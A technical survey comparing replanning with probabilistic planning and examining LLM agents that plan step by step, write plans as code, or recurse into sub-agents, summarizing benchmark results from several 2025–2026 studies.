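Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, characterized the problems on which a replanner does worse than a planner that takes probabilities into account. They called such problems probabilistically interesting. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarizes their conditions:

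- There is more than one way to reach the goal.
- The agent's choices affect which way it takes.
- At some point, two actions both leave a chance of reaching the goal, but one is more likely to lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach it.

In one example, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put it back. Climbing down without it takes fewer steps but carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Both versions of FF-Replan would climb, since neither takes account of the fall. A third version gives an outcome of probability p a cost of −log p, so less likely outcomes have higher costs. Calling for help is certain to work and therefore has a cost of zero, so this version correctly chooses it.

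But penalizing unlikely outcomes doesn't always help. Suppose a delivery robot must reach the far side of a frozen pond. It can cross the ice in three moves, each with a 5 percent chance of breaking through and destroying it. Or it can follow a muddy path around the pond, which takes ten moves if it never slips. Each move on the path has a 20 percent chance of slipping and leaving the robot where it is. Slipping does no other harm, and the path takes 10/0.8 = 12.5 moves on average.

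| How the planner compares the routes | Ice | Path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of moves, assuming the most likely outcomes | 3 | 10 | Ice |
| Number of moves, assuming the most helpful outcomes | 3 | 10 | Ice |
| Chance that nothing at all goes wrong | 0.95³ = 86% | 0.8¹⁰ = 11% | Ice |
| Chance of arriving in the end | 86% | 100% | Path |

The third row is equivalent to adding up the costs −log p. It treats a slip in the mud as being as bad as falling through the ice, because it covers only one course of events and leaves out what the agent could still do after a mishap. Replanning can't correct this choice, because the robot sees nothing unexpected if the ice holds and can't recover if it breaks. A robot that crossed the pond twenty times this way would have less than a 5 percent chance of surviving.

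The ice can still be the better choice if little is lost when the robot fails. The path takes about 9.6 more moves on average and raises the chance of arriving by about 14 percentage points, so it is worth taking if the delivery and the robot together are worth more than about 68 moves.

The best plan for the pond is to follow the path and repeat any move that fails, which doesn't require a branch. The replanner went wrong by ignoring the chance of the ice breaking when it chose a route, and a planner can take that chance into account without planning a response to every outcome. Yoon and colleagues suggested simulating each available action several times, letting FF-Replan choose all the later moves, and taking the action with the best average result. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on exploding blocks. The method looks only one choice ahead, though. At the pond,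 FF-Replan would turn back after the first move along the path, because the ice would still be the shorter route, so simulations of both first moves would lead onto the ice.

Some problems do call for a test. Suppose the ice is safe on 80 percent of days and certain to break on the others, and the robot can spend one move drilling a hole to find out. If it drills and then picks the right route, it always arrives, after an average of

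1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 5.9 moves

This is less than half the length of the path. A replanner that assumes the ice is safe has no reason to drill, since the hole would only confirm its assumption. The robot could choose its route after drilling instead of planning both branches in full, but it must recognize beforehand that the result might change what it should do.

### Whole plans or single steps for language model agents

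Most language model agents replan more often than FF-Replan. They make one tool call, read the result and decide on the next call, even if nothing unexpected has happened. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with planning all the calls in advance and replanning only when one fails.

The agents looked up answers to questions such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A whole plan for this question has four calls: find Google, find Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare that company with Google. Later calls can refer to earlier results by number, so the model can write the plan before it knows the parent company's name.

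The experiment used about 2,000 questions answered from structured databases, taken from KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ. Another 1,000 came from HotpotQA, which requires searching Wikipedia, and many of these combined several questions into one. The models tested were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025. Both kinds of agent had the same tools and worked examples, and could make up to thirty calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

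In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two approaches came within four percentage points of each other. Gemini-3-Flash did far better with whole plans on GrailQA and GraphQ, while Qwen3 did better step by step on HotpotQA. The table includes these three exceptions and two other cases in which agents often repeated a call with the same arguments.

| Model and questions | Accuracy: whole plan | Accuracy: step by step | Repeated a call: whole plan | Repeated a call: step by step |
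|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, HotpotQA | 54.5% | 51.9% | 5.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

In one case, Gemini-3-Flash, choosing one step at a time, searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and soon repeated the search. When it wrote whole plans, it reworded its searches and turned to another part of the question. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a plan all the way to the answer makes a model reconsider its strategy, whereas a model choosing one step can easily repeat the last one. Repetition doesn't always lower accuracy much. GPT-5-mini repeated itself in 39.5 percent of its step-by-step HotpotQA runs but scored only about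 one point lower than with whole plans.

The clearest difference was in cost. Whole plans generally needed two to three times fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that works step by step has to reread its instructions and tool descriptions before every call. If these take P tokens, and each call and its result add r more, then n calls require it to read

nP + r · n(n − 1)/2

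tokens. With P = 6,000, r = 200 and n = 8, this is 53,600. An agent that plans once and replans once reads at most about 13,600. The saving was largest on KQA Pro, which had 27 tools to describe, and smallest on HotpotQA, which had two. It came mainly from reading. GPT-5-mini also wrote less with whole plans, but the other three models wrote more.

Step-by-step agents gained no consistent advantage on harder questions or with less reliable tools. Longer chains of calls and more parallel branches reduced accuracy for both step-by-step agents and whole plans, usually by similar amounts. Otani and colleagues also made the tools stricter by requiring exact database terms, so that asking for "employees" failed if the database used "employee_counts", and by limiting each Wikipedia search to a single document. Most of the resulting losses were again similar, with exceptions on HotpotQA. Gemini-3-Flash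 lost 19 points there step by step but only 6.5 with whole plans, and repeated a call in two-thirds of its step-by-step runs. GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points with whole plans on the same questions and none step by step.

Replanning suits these conditions for much the same reason that it suits dropped blocks. The questions were well defined, and the tools only looked things up, so a failed call changed nothing and the agent could safely try again. Otani and colleagues expect that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks, where an agent has to find out what is there before it can plan.

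### Revising a program while it runs

An agent that plans ahead still has to decide how much of the plan to change when it looks again. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, studied agents that write their plans as programs. They paused a running program before one of its tool calls and had a language model review it, with one of three levels of permission:

- **Keep:** the program continues unchanged.
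- **Edit:** the reviewer may also change the data in the next call, such as a file name.
- **Replace:** the reviewer may do either of these, or rewrite everything that has not run yet.

Under all three, the agent could still plan its next piece of code after finishing the current one. The tasks came from file-system work with a limit of 100 calls, ALFWorld's simulated households, and AppWorld's simulated phone and web apps. The reviewer was a single model in either a fast mode or a slower reasoning mode. The ranges in the table cover several runs on the same tasks.

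| Tasks | Keep | Edit | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file-system tasks, reasoning reviewer | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file-system tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 ALFWorld tasks in 52 scenes, either reviewer | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 ALFWorld tasks in 4 scenes, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 AppWorld tasks, fast reviewer | 414 | 413 | 416 |

A reviewer that is allowed to replace the program can also keep it, so the broadest permission can give worse results only if the reviewer uses it badly. The fast reviewer used it badly in several runs, and in one set of ALFWorld tasks it failed seven that the original programs completed. Replacement had a small advantage on AppWorld, but that isn't good evidence for it because each new program also received a fresh allowance of calls.

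Replacing the program helped most when it had a flaw that editing a single call couldn't fix. One program, which had to combine information about 150 students, read their files one at a time and ran out of calls. A reviewer rewrote it to read many files per call, and it finished. Another program misread student records because some addresses contained commas, and a rewrite corrected how it split the lines.

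Sometimes a smaller change was enough. In one run, a reviewer that could only make edits expanded the list of files in the next call from 2 to 75, and the task took 11 calls instead of 25. The reviewer with the broadest permission could have made the same edit at the same point, but it let the program continue unchanged.

The most striking failures came from a task of sorting files into folders by date. The original program hit a real error, a missing folder, so it needed a repair. In two failed runs, the fast reviewer replaced the program 71 and 62 times. Ning and colleagues later ran each replacement without further interference. They found that 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 would have completed the task, so the reviewer had repeatedly discarded working programs before they could finish.

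If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of replacing the program before each call, a repair that takes twenty calls has only a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing before the program is replaced. McDermott's robot had a similar problem when a new plan made it restart its smoke signals.

Making the agent stick to its first repair didn't help overall. Ning and colleagues took 23 runs in which a reviewer had replaced the program, kept only the first replacement, and allowed no more reviews. Successes fell from 14 to 11. In the three runs that changed, the first repair had been incomplete and a later review had finished the job. In a separate test on 20 new programs, they protected each replacement for five calls. This reduced the tokens the models wrote by 19.4 percent, but completed tasks fell from 14 to 13. The lost task was another one about reading student files. Without protection, the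 reviewer had switched at call 88 to reading 300 files at once, just in time to finish the task.

### When to plan for a surprise in advance

A rough calculation shows when a prepared branch is worth having. Suppose a certain surprise has probability p. Planning a reply in advance costs c, planning one afterward costs r, and the delay while the agent replans does damage d. Preparing the reply is then worthwhile if

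c < p(r + d)

If planning takes as long beforehand as it does after the surprise, and waiting does no harm (c = r and d = 0), preparing is never worthwhile unless the surprise is certain. If the surprise has a 5 percent chance and a plan takes one minute, preparing is worthwhile only when the harm from the delay is equivalent to more than 19 minutes of planning. The delay after a failed database search does far less harm than that. The delay does enough harm when a robot starts to tip over on a slope, because the robot may be on its side before a planner returns anything.

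This calculation assumes that some reply exists. After a dead end there is none, so the agent has to weigh the risk before it acts, as in the pond example. A language model agent could replan freely among steps it can undo, such as searching a mailbox or copying a file, and compare the risks only before steps it can't, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

Planning and observing also vary in how much computation they need. Even FF-Replan failed two of the larger block-stacking problems in 2004, apparently because FF took too long, and it planned from scratch after every unexpected outcome. In Otani and colleagues' experiments, observing took little computation because ordinary software could check whether a call had failed, and the model had to read the results only when one did. Ning and colleagues had a model review the program itself, which took far more computation.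 With the reasoning reviewer that could replace programs, the models completed two more of the 87 ALFWorld tasks than without reviews, but wrote almost thirty times as many tokens.

Replanning also depends on the agent noticing that something has gone wrong. The competition server gave FF-Replan the complete and correct state after every action. A language model agent that replans only after an error or an empty result won't react to a search that returns a different person with the same name, or to a program that misreads an address and carries on. Catching such mistakes requires tests in the plan, such as comparing the number of records read with the number of students. The plan then contains branches again, even if a failed test only triggers replanning.

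## Do language model agents act better when they write their plans as code?

A language model agent can write the tests and loops in its plan during the task, or a programmer can write them beforehand. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the task of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each one and writing a report, which needs almost no planning.

In the most common arrangement, the model chooses each call in turn. It requests page 1, reads it, writes a summary, requests page 2, and continues until it decides to write the report. Nothing outside the model tracks its progress. In Qi and colleagues' illustration, the model fetches page 1 twice, skips page 5 or stops too early.

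Alternatively, a programmer writes the loop and calls the model only for the parts that need judgment:

```
summaries = []
for url in urls:
    page = fetch(url)
    summaries.append(ask_model("Summarize this page", page))
report = ask_model("Write a report", summaries)
```

In a third arrangement, the model writes a program and the harness runs it. It could be identical to a program that a programmer wrote, but a programmer can test a program before anyone depends on it, while the harness usually runs the model's program seconds after the model writes it.

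| Arrangement | Who decides the control flow | When | What could make the agent skip page 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses each call | The model | Before every call | Any one of its choices |
| Model writes a program | The model | Once, before the program runs | A mistake in the program |
| People write the program | Programmers | Before the task begins | A mistake in the program, which they can find by testing |

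The loop also avoids the rereading that makes step-by-step agents use so many tokens. If each page is 5,000 tokens long, a model that chooses every call reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 8) = 180,000 tokens of web pages. With the loop, it reads each page once, for a total of 40,000 tokens, plus the short summaries.

A program that the model writes can only do this if it has a function like `ask_model`. Ordinary code can fetch eight pages and remove the menus, but it can't summarize them. Without such a function, the program has to print the text for the model to read afterward. (Letting a model call itself from code raises problems of its own, which the next section covers.)

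### From robot programs to tool calls

*Code as Policies*, a 2022 project from Google researchers, had a language model write short Python programs for robots. The programs could loop over the objects a camera had detected and check their positions. CodeAct (2024) applied the idea to software agents by replacing structured tool calls with Python. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success by up to 20 percent on tasks with several tools and needed 30 percent fewer turns.

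AI companies began to build this into their products in 2025. Agents more commonly call tools in JSON, a text format for structured data, and many reach their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, 2025) describes how Cloudflare turns MCP tools into functions in the programming language TypeScript. The model then has a single tool, which runs code in a sealed environment that can reach the outside world only through those functions. Varda and Pai argued that models write code better than tool calls because their training data contains millions of real programs but only contrived examples of tool calls. By March 2026, Cloudflare had turned Code Mode on by default in one of its products (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026).

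Anthropic released its version in November 2025, and the agent company Letta followed a week later with one for any model, according to Letta's *Programmatic Tool Calling with Any LLM* (2025). Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how the model writes Python code that calls tools as functions. The code pauses at each call until the result arrives. The result goes to the code, and the model sees only what the program finally prints. For example, one script can look up 20 employees, add up their thousands of expenses and print only the names of the few who exceeded their budgets.

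### What controlled comparisons have found

Code usually saves tokens, but whether it also makes agents more successful depends on the model and the task. In Anthropic's internal tests, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, scores also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8 percent. Each turn there needs only one or two calls, so a script has little to combine.

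Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found a similar pattern with GPT models and tools from ten MCP servers. Writing code took fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns, and produced work of comparable quality. Code suited calculations and unit conversions best. Tasks that involved reading Wikipedia or Reddit sometimes went better one call at a time, because the model could adjust its approach after each result. If a program is based on a wrong assumption, the model may have to rewrite the whole program.

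Patel and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 problems from BFCL v4, a standard test of tool calling. Eleven models did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0 percent) than with JSON (78.6 percent). The lower average was due to three OpenAI models that often wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, which made any script longer than one line fail to run. The other eleven averaged about 82 percent with code and 78 percent with JSON.

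This study tested only whether models write the right calls. Its tools just returned the arguments they received. In one problem, a model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The tool didn't return a circumference, so the program calculated the value itself. An agent that misunderstands what its tools return could therefore still do well.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 119 tasks, such as adding up invoices or updating records in several systems. The simulated tools returned real data, and the study checked whether the models actually completed each task.

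| Model | Success: direct calls | Success: code | Tokens per task: direct calls | Tokens per task: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Part of the saving came from reading fewer tool descriptions, not from loops or branches. Agents that made direct calls had to read descriptions of all 42 tools, while those that wrote code could search for the few they needed. Rai also ran a fairer comparison in which a small model first picked a few tools for both kinds of agent. Code still led by 16, 7 and 11 percentage points. But the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and once Rai allowed for this, only code's advantage with Qwen on a combined measure of success, tokens and time remained statistically significant.

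Agents that can already write scripts gain less from having to do so. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the usual tools of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with one that runs code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. The table compares the cost of this code-only setup with that of the cheapest alternative, which was either the agent's normal tools or mainly a command line.

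| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a result from files | 24.6% cheaper | 6.7% cheaper (not significant) |
| Repairing existing software | 14.4% more expensive (not significant) | 19.9% cheaper |

Codex saved money on repairs by putting about 2.5 operations into each step instead of one. Claude Code had to write a Python script for every small edit, though most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed anyway.

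On office tasks, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that programmatic tool calling used fewer tokens than direct calls and did about as well or slightly better. Agents with only a command line beat both on quality and cost. This result doesn't count against code, because a command line also runs programs. It suggests that restricting programs to a list of approved tools makes agents less effective and more expensive, which a company may still accept for security reasons.

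Code also helps keep agents from running out of steps. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), researchers discarded some practice runs while preparing training data. Among the discarded runs, 25.76 percent of those with JSON calls had exceeded the step limit, compared with 0.02 percent of those with Python. One Python step can contain a loop, while each JSON step in this study made a single call.

### Do small errors add up?

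Qi and colleagues don't think it is enough for the model to write code, because its plan may be wrong and a computer will run it anyway. They argue that people should write the control flow whenever they know a task's structure beforehand, and that the model should supply only judgments.

Their argument is about probability. A language model samples its output, so every decision about what to do next has some chance of being wrong. If each decision is correct with probability p, the chance that n decisions are all correct is

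pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the chance of getting every decision right, pⁿ, is about 37 percent. A better model has a higher p, but its chance still approaches zero as the task gets longer. At 99.9 percent per decision, it falls to 37 percent after 1,000 decisions. A `for` loop, by contrast, visits every item on its list, however long, unless the program stops with an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Changing either assumption makes a large difference, even if the average error rate stays at 1 percent per decision:

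| Assumption | Chance that 100 decisions leave no lasting error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none corrected | 37% |
| Half the tasks have no errors; the other half have 2% per decision | 57% |
| Independent errors, half corrected | 61% |
| Independent errors, nine in ten corrected | 90% |

Errors often cluster in practice, as repeated calls did in Otani and colleagues' experiments. Patel and colleagues' results provide a rough test of whether errors are independent. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to list many tool calls in a single JSON response, a job much like visiting every page on a list. If each call had an independent 1 percent chance of going missing, the list would be complete about half the time with 70 calls and 37 percent of the time with 100. Claude's lists were always complete with up to 70 calls and never with 100, while GPT-5.6-Sol still produced complete lists at 100. These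 were small tests of calls made all at once, but the results look much more like a capacity limit than independent errors at a constant rate.

Clustering doesn't always help. Qi and colleagues expect errors to become more common as the model's context fills up. If they do, a long task will go worse than its first few steps would suggest.

Their answer to the second assumption is that a model also samples its decision to retry, so corrections lower the error rate without guaranteeing anything. This is true when the model has to detect its own mistakes, but ordinary code can detect some of them. Suppose the model chooses every call, and a short program then compares its summaries with the list of eight addresses and asks the model to summarize any missing pages. A skipped page then requires one more call instead of spoiling the report, and for longer lists the repair work grows only in proportion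 to the number of skipped pages. This check gives much of the benefit of writing the loop in code. It can't undo an email sent to the wrong person, so the program has to control steps like that before they happen.

Writing the loop in code also does not reduce errors of judgment. If a program calls a model for 100 summaries and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being accurate, the chance that all are accurate is again 37 percent.

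### The OSWorld result

Qi and colleagues support their argument with a program that operates a computer through its graphical interface. With a limit of 15 steps, it scored 86.8 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The best earlier result in their comparison was 80.4 percent, from a specialized model called Holo3, which was allowed 100 steps.

These overall scores are hard to compare. The program attempted only three of OSWorld's domains, and no single weighting of those domains produces both 86.8 for the program and 80.4 for Holo3. The other entries, taken from a public leaderboard, were different systems, mostly built on different models. One of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the program, so it is most useful to compare those two, domain by domain.

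| Domain | Sonnet 4.6 on its own, up to 100 steps | Sonnet 4.6 in the program, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications together | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

The gains are large, but they don't show that moving the loop into code caused them. People wrote the program for these domains, so it may contain useful knowledge about the tasks. Testing the same program with the model in charge of the loop would separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of moving the loop, but Qi and colleagues report no such test. They also accept that open-ended work, such as research with no known stages, may go better when the model decides what to do next.

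### Faults that come with code

A model that makes one call at a time sees each result before deciding what to do with it, but a model that writes a program has to decide beforehand, so it may guess wrongly what a tool returns. For example, the program might expect a list of pages when the tool returns a single record containing the list.

Rai measured how much these guesses matter by removing the descriptions of what each tool returns. Gemma's success with code fell from 89.1 to 66.4 percent and Nemotron's from 55.5 to 16.0 percent, both well below their results with direct calls. Qwen lost less than two points. For the two weaker models, the descriptions made more difference than choosing their tools in advance. Yet many tools come without such descriptions. In Varda and Pai's example for Cloudflare's system, the functions specify their inputs but give the output type as "any". Anthropic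 advises developers to document the format of every result.

A wrong guess often stops the program with an error, which the model can read and correct. Wrong guesses that let the program finish are worse. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common failures on tasks with several tools raise no error. In one example, a program looks for a hotel without a pool by passing "-pool" as a preference. The tool doesn't support this, but the program runs anyway.

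LeVine and colleagues compared ways to catch such mistakes, using seven models on M3ToolEval, a benchmark from the CodeAct project. Programs written in one attempt succeeded 62 percent of the time. Running them and letting the model revise them after errors raised this to 74 percent. Their own method reached 86 percent without running anything first. A model writes a checklist for the task from the tools' documentation, such as whether each argument comes from an earlier result, and another call to the model checks the program against it. The method did worse than a single attempt when the documentation gave the wrong names for arguments. (Restricted languages allow stricter checks, which a later section describes.)

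A mistake in a branch that has never run can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the model adds a branch for pages that require a login and misspells a function name inside it. Python doesn't look the name up until it reaches that line, so the program works until the first such page. If one page in a hundred requires a login, a trial on eight pages has a 92 percent chance of never entering the branch, and a trial on a hundred pages still has a 37 percent chance. Direct calls avoid this fault because the model decides how to handle a login page only when it reaches one.

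**One mistake can also spread through a whole loop.** Suppose the program passes only the first 500 characters of each page to `ask_model`, and on this site those contain a cookie notice. The report then has eight summaries of cookie notices. A model reading the first page itself would probably have noticed the problem. Programmatic calling saves tokens by keeping such results away from the model, so the model can't see that they are wrong.

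A program need not make more errors on average than separate decisions do. If a model handles 1,000 records one at a time and gets 1 percent of them wrong, about ten will almost always be wrong. If it writes a program that has a 1 percent chance of mishandling all of them, there are usually no errors, but one time in a hundred there are a thousand, so the average is also ten. Which is worse depends on the job. Ten wrong payments may be easier to correct than a thousand, but a fault in every record is much easier to find, because checking any one record reveals it.

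For this reason, the tool instructions in *ProgAgent* (2026) require the model to print and inspect the first result before it processes many items. For the eight pages, the model would fetch one and read its text before writing the loop. This takes one more turn and catches both the cookie notices and a wrong guess about the format, but not a login page later in the list. If the model included a test for login pages, the program can stop at one and return control to the model.

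## Does recursion make language model agents more capable or less reliable?

In the web page example, the program calls a model once per page to get a summary. If each call instead starts another agent, which can start agents of its own, the system is recursive. Each new agent has a fresh context, so it reads only its subtask and not what its caller has read, and it returns only its answer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, illustrate this with arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. Suppose an agent has to double 2, square the result and add 1:

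| Step | What the active agent reads | What it does | Contexts waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 1 to the square of double 2 | Calls an agent to find the square | None |
| 2 | Square double 2 | Calls an agent to double 2 | The addition |
| 3 | Double 2 | Returns 4 | The addition, the square |
| 4 | Square 4 | Returns 6, the last digit of 16 | The addition |
| 5 | Add 1 to 6 | Returns 7 | None |

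The waiting contexts form a stack, like the unfinished calls of the block-clearing program. The stack can grow very large, but the model reads only the top context.

### What depth adds in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes what a model could compute if only the length of its active context were limited. The table shows the result when that length is polynomial in the problem's size.

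| How the model works | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One growing context | P |
| One context, with regular summaries of earlier work | PSPACE |
| Nested calls up to a fixed depth | PSPACE |
| Nested calls of any depth | EXPTIME |

A model that keeps everything it writes fills its context after a polynomial number of steps. If it replaces old work with summaries, it can continue for as long as the summaries fit. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that no other way of managing a single context does better. Recursion to a fixed depth does no better either, because it only multiplies the total context length by a constant.

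With unlimited recursion depth, a context of length S is enough for computations of up to about 2ˢ steps. Roughly, the proof treats a computer's memory as a row of cells, where each cell's content depends only on what that cell and its neighbors held one step earlier. To find what cell 17 holds after step 1,000,000, a model can call itself to find what cells 16, 17 and 18 held after step 999,999, and so on back to the start. Each call has to name only a cell and a step, so the contexts stay short even though the calls are nested a million deep.

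Recursion overtakes summaries only when the number of nested contexts is more than polynomial, which is far deeper than any agent in use goes. A polynomial number of contexts takes up only polynomial memory in total, so the problems it can solve are still in PSPACE, which summaries can already reach. The theorem also sets no limit on time, and the model may have to answer the same question many times unless something stores the answers. It assumes that the context is at least as long as the original input and that the model carries out every step correctly. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it.

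They also showed that a more elaborate harness, with tools and several models, can't solve more problems under the same limits unless the tools do the hard computation themselves.

### Why a fresh context can help

If agents with one or two levels of calls do better in practice, this theorem can't be the reason. They may do better because a short, relevant context makes each step easier to get right.

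Yang, Srebro and Li tested this by training small models to reproduce the step-by-step search an exact solver uses to decide which player wins from a position on a 4×4 Go board. The models had the same design and learned from the same searches, and differed only in how they managed their context.

| | One growing context | One context, old work erased | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
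| Whole search correct, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest context | 16,356 tokens | 595 tokens | 54 tokens |

Erasing old work shortened the longest context by 96 percent but barely changed the accuracy, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A model with 3 billion parameters, trained to solve logic puzzles by recursive backtracking, got 98 percent of the easy puzzles right, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones, where guessing scores 50 percent. Much larger models scored at most 53 percent on the hard puzzles, but they were only prompted, while the recursive model had trained on easy and medium puzzles of the same kind. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of recursion itself.

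The arithmetic experiments of Yang, Li and colleagues suggest a better explanation for the Go results. On problems about as long as those in training, a model that saw all earlier work did as well as a recursive one. When the written-out solution was 25 to 50 percent longer than any in training, the recursive model was 99.3 percent accurate and the other model only 24.5 percent. A model that sees all earlier work can learn a shortcut, such as copying a number from an earlier step that usually happens to equal the answer. The recursive model can't learn this shortcut because it sees only the current subtask, such as "square 4". This helps only if the subtask contains everything needed to solve it.

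### Recursion over very long inputs

Recursion alone doesn't help a model read an input that is too long for its context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) solved this problem in *Recursive Language Models* by keeping the input out of the context and storing it as a variable in a Python session. The model is given only a few facts about the input, such as its length, and writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece.

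At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, its code can call models that answer directly. From depth 2 on, the code can start agents with their own Python sessions. The table shows scores out of 100 on four tasks: answering questions about large collections of code, answering research questions with 1,000 documents to search, OOLONG (sorting thousands of short questions into categories and comparing the totals), and a variant of OOLONG that asks for all pairs of users who meet some condition.

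| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, documents | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
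| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the gain did not require recursion. The documents were far too long for GPT-5's context, and storing them in a variable was enough to raise its score from 0 to 88. Calls to other models helped most on OOLONG and the pairs task, where almost every line needs a judgment about its meaning. Without such calls, the code had to rely on keywords.

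Recursing beyond depth 1 helped GPT-5 mainly on the pairs task, and it lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on three of the four tasks. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the drop to syntax errors. At depth 1 only the top agent writes code, but at depth 2 the agents it calls write code too, and their errors corrupt the answers they return.

Some failures were unrelated to syntax. In one run on the pairs task, Qwen3-Coder assembled the answer in a variable, worked it out again five times, and then returned a different, wrong answer.

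GPT-5.2 also had mixed results on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many connected parts. At depth 1, its overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 65.6 percent overall and beat the model alone in every subject. Dividing the problems well was evidently a large part of the difficulty, as it was for the planner that needed people to supply subtasks for its short programs.

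### A reproduction with mixed results

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The two tasks were OOLONG and finding a phrase hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
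| Kimi, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 scored below depth 1 in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. However, Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance.

The increase in running time is much clearer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a hidden phrase on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi's large drop on OOLONG suggests that recursion can hurt a model that already handles long texts well. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is less informative, because the model on its own had found the answers but written them in the wrong format.

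In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to report the "magic numbers" hidden in a text. It answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which had nothing to do with the text.

These results conflict less with the original ones than they seem to. On OOLONG, GPT-5 gained only half a point from depth 2, and Wang did not run the pairs task, where depth had helped GPT-5 most.

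### Stopping runaway delegation

A recursive agent can hand its whole task to a copy of itself, which does the same, so that no agent ever does the work. It can also start far too many agents at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because the model otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

The simplest protection is a depth limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists it among the limits in popular agent frameworks, along with caps on turns, time, retries and spending. In 663 agent configurations from GitHub, *λ_A* (2026) found six other ways to stop an agent that never receives an explicit instruction to stop. One of these, a cap on iterations, appeared in 86 configurations.

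A depth limit ends the chain of copies but doesn't keep the number of agents small. If each agent can start b others and calls can be nested d deep, there may be as many as

1 + b + b² + ... + bᵈ

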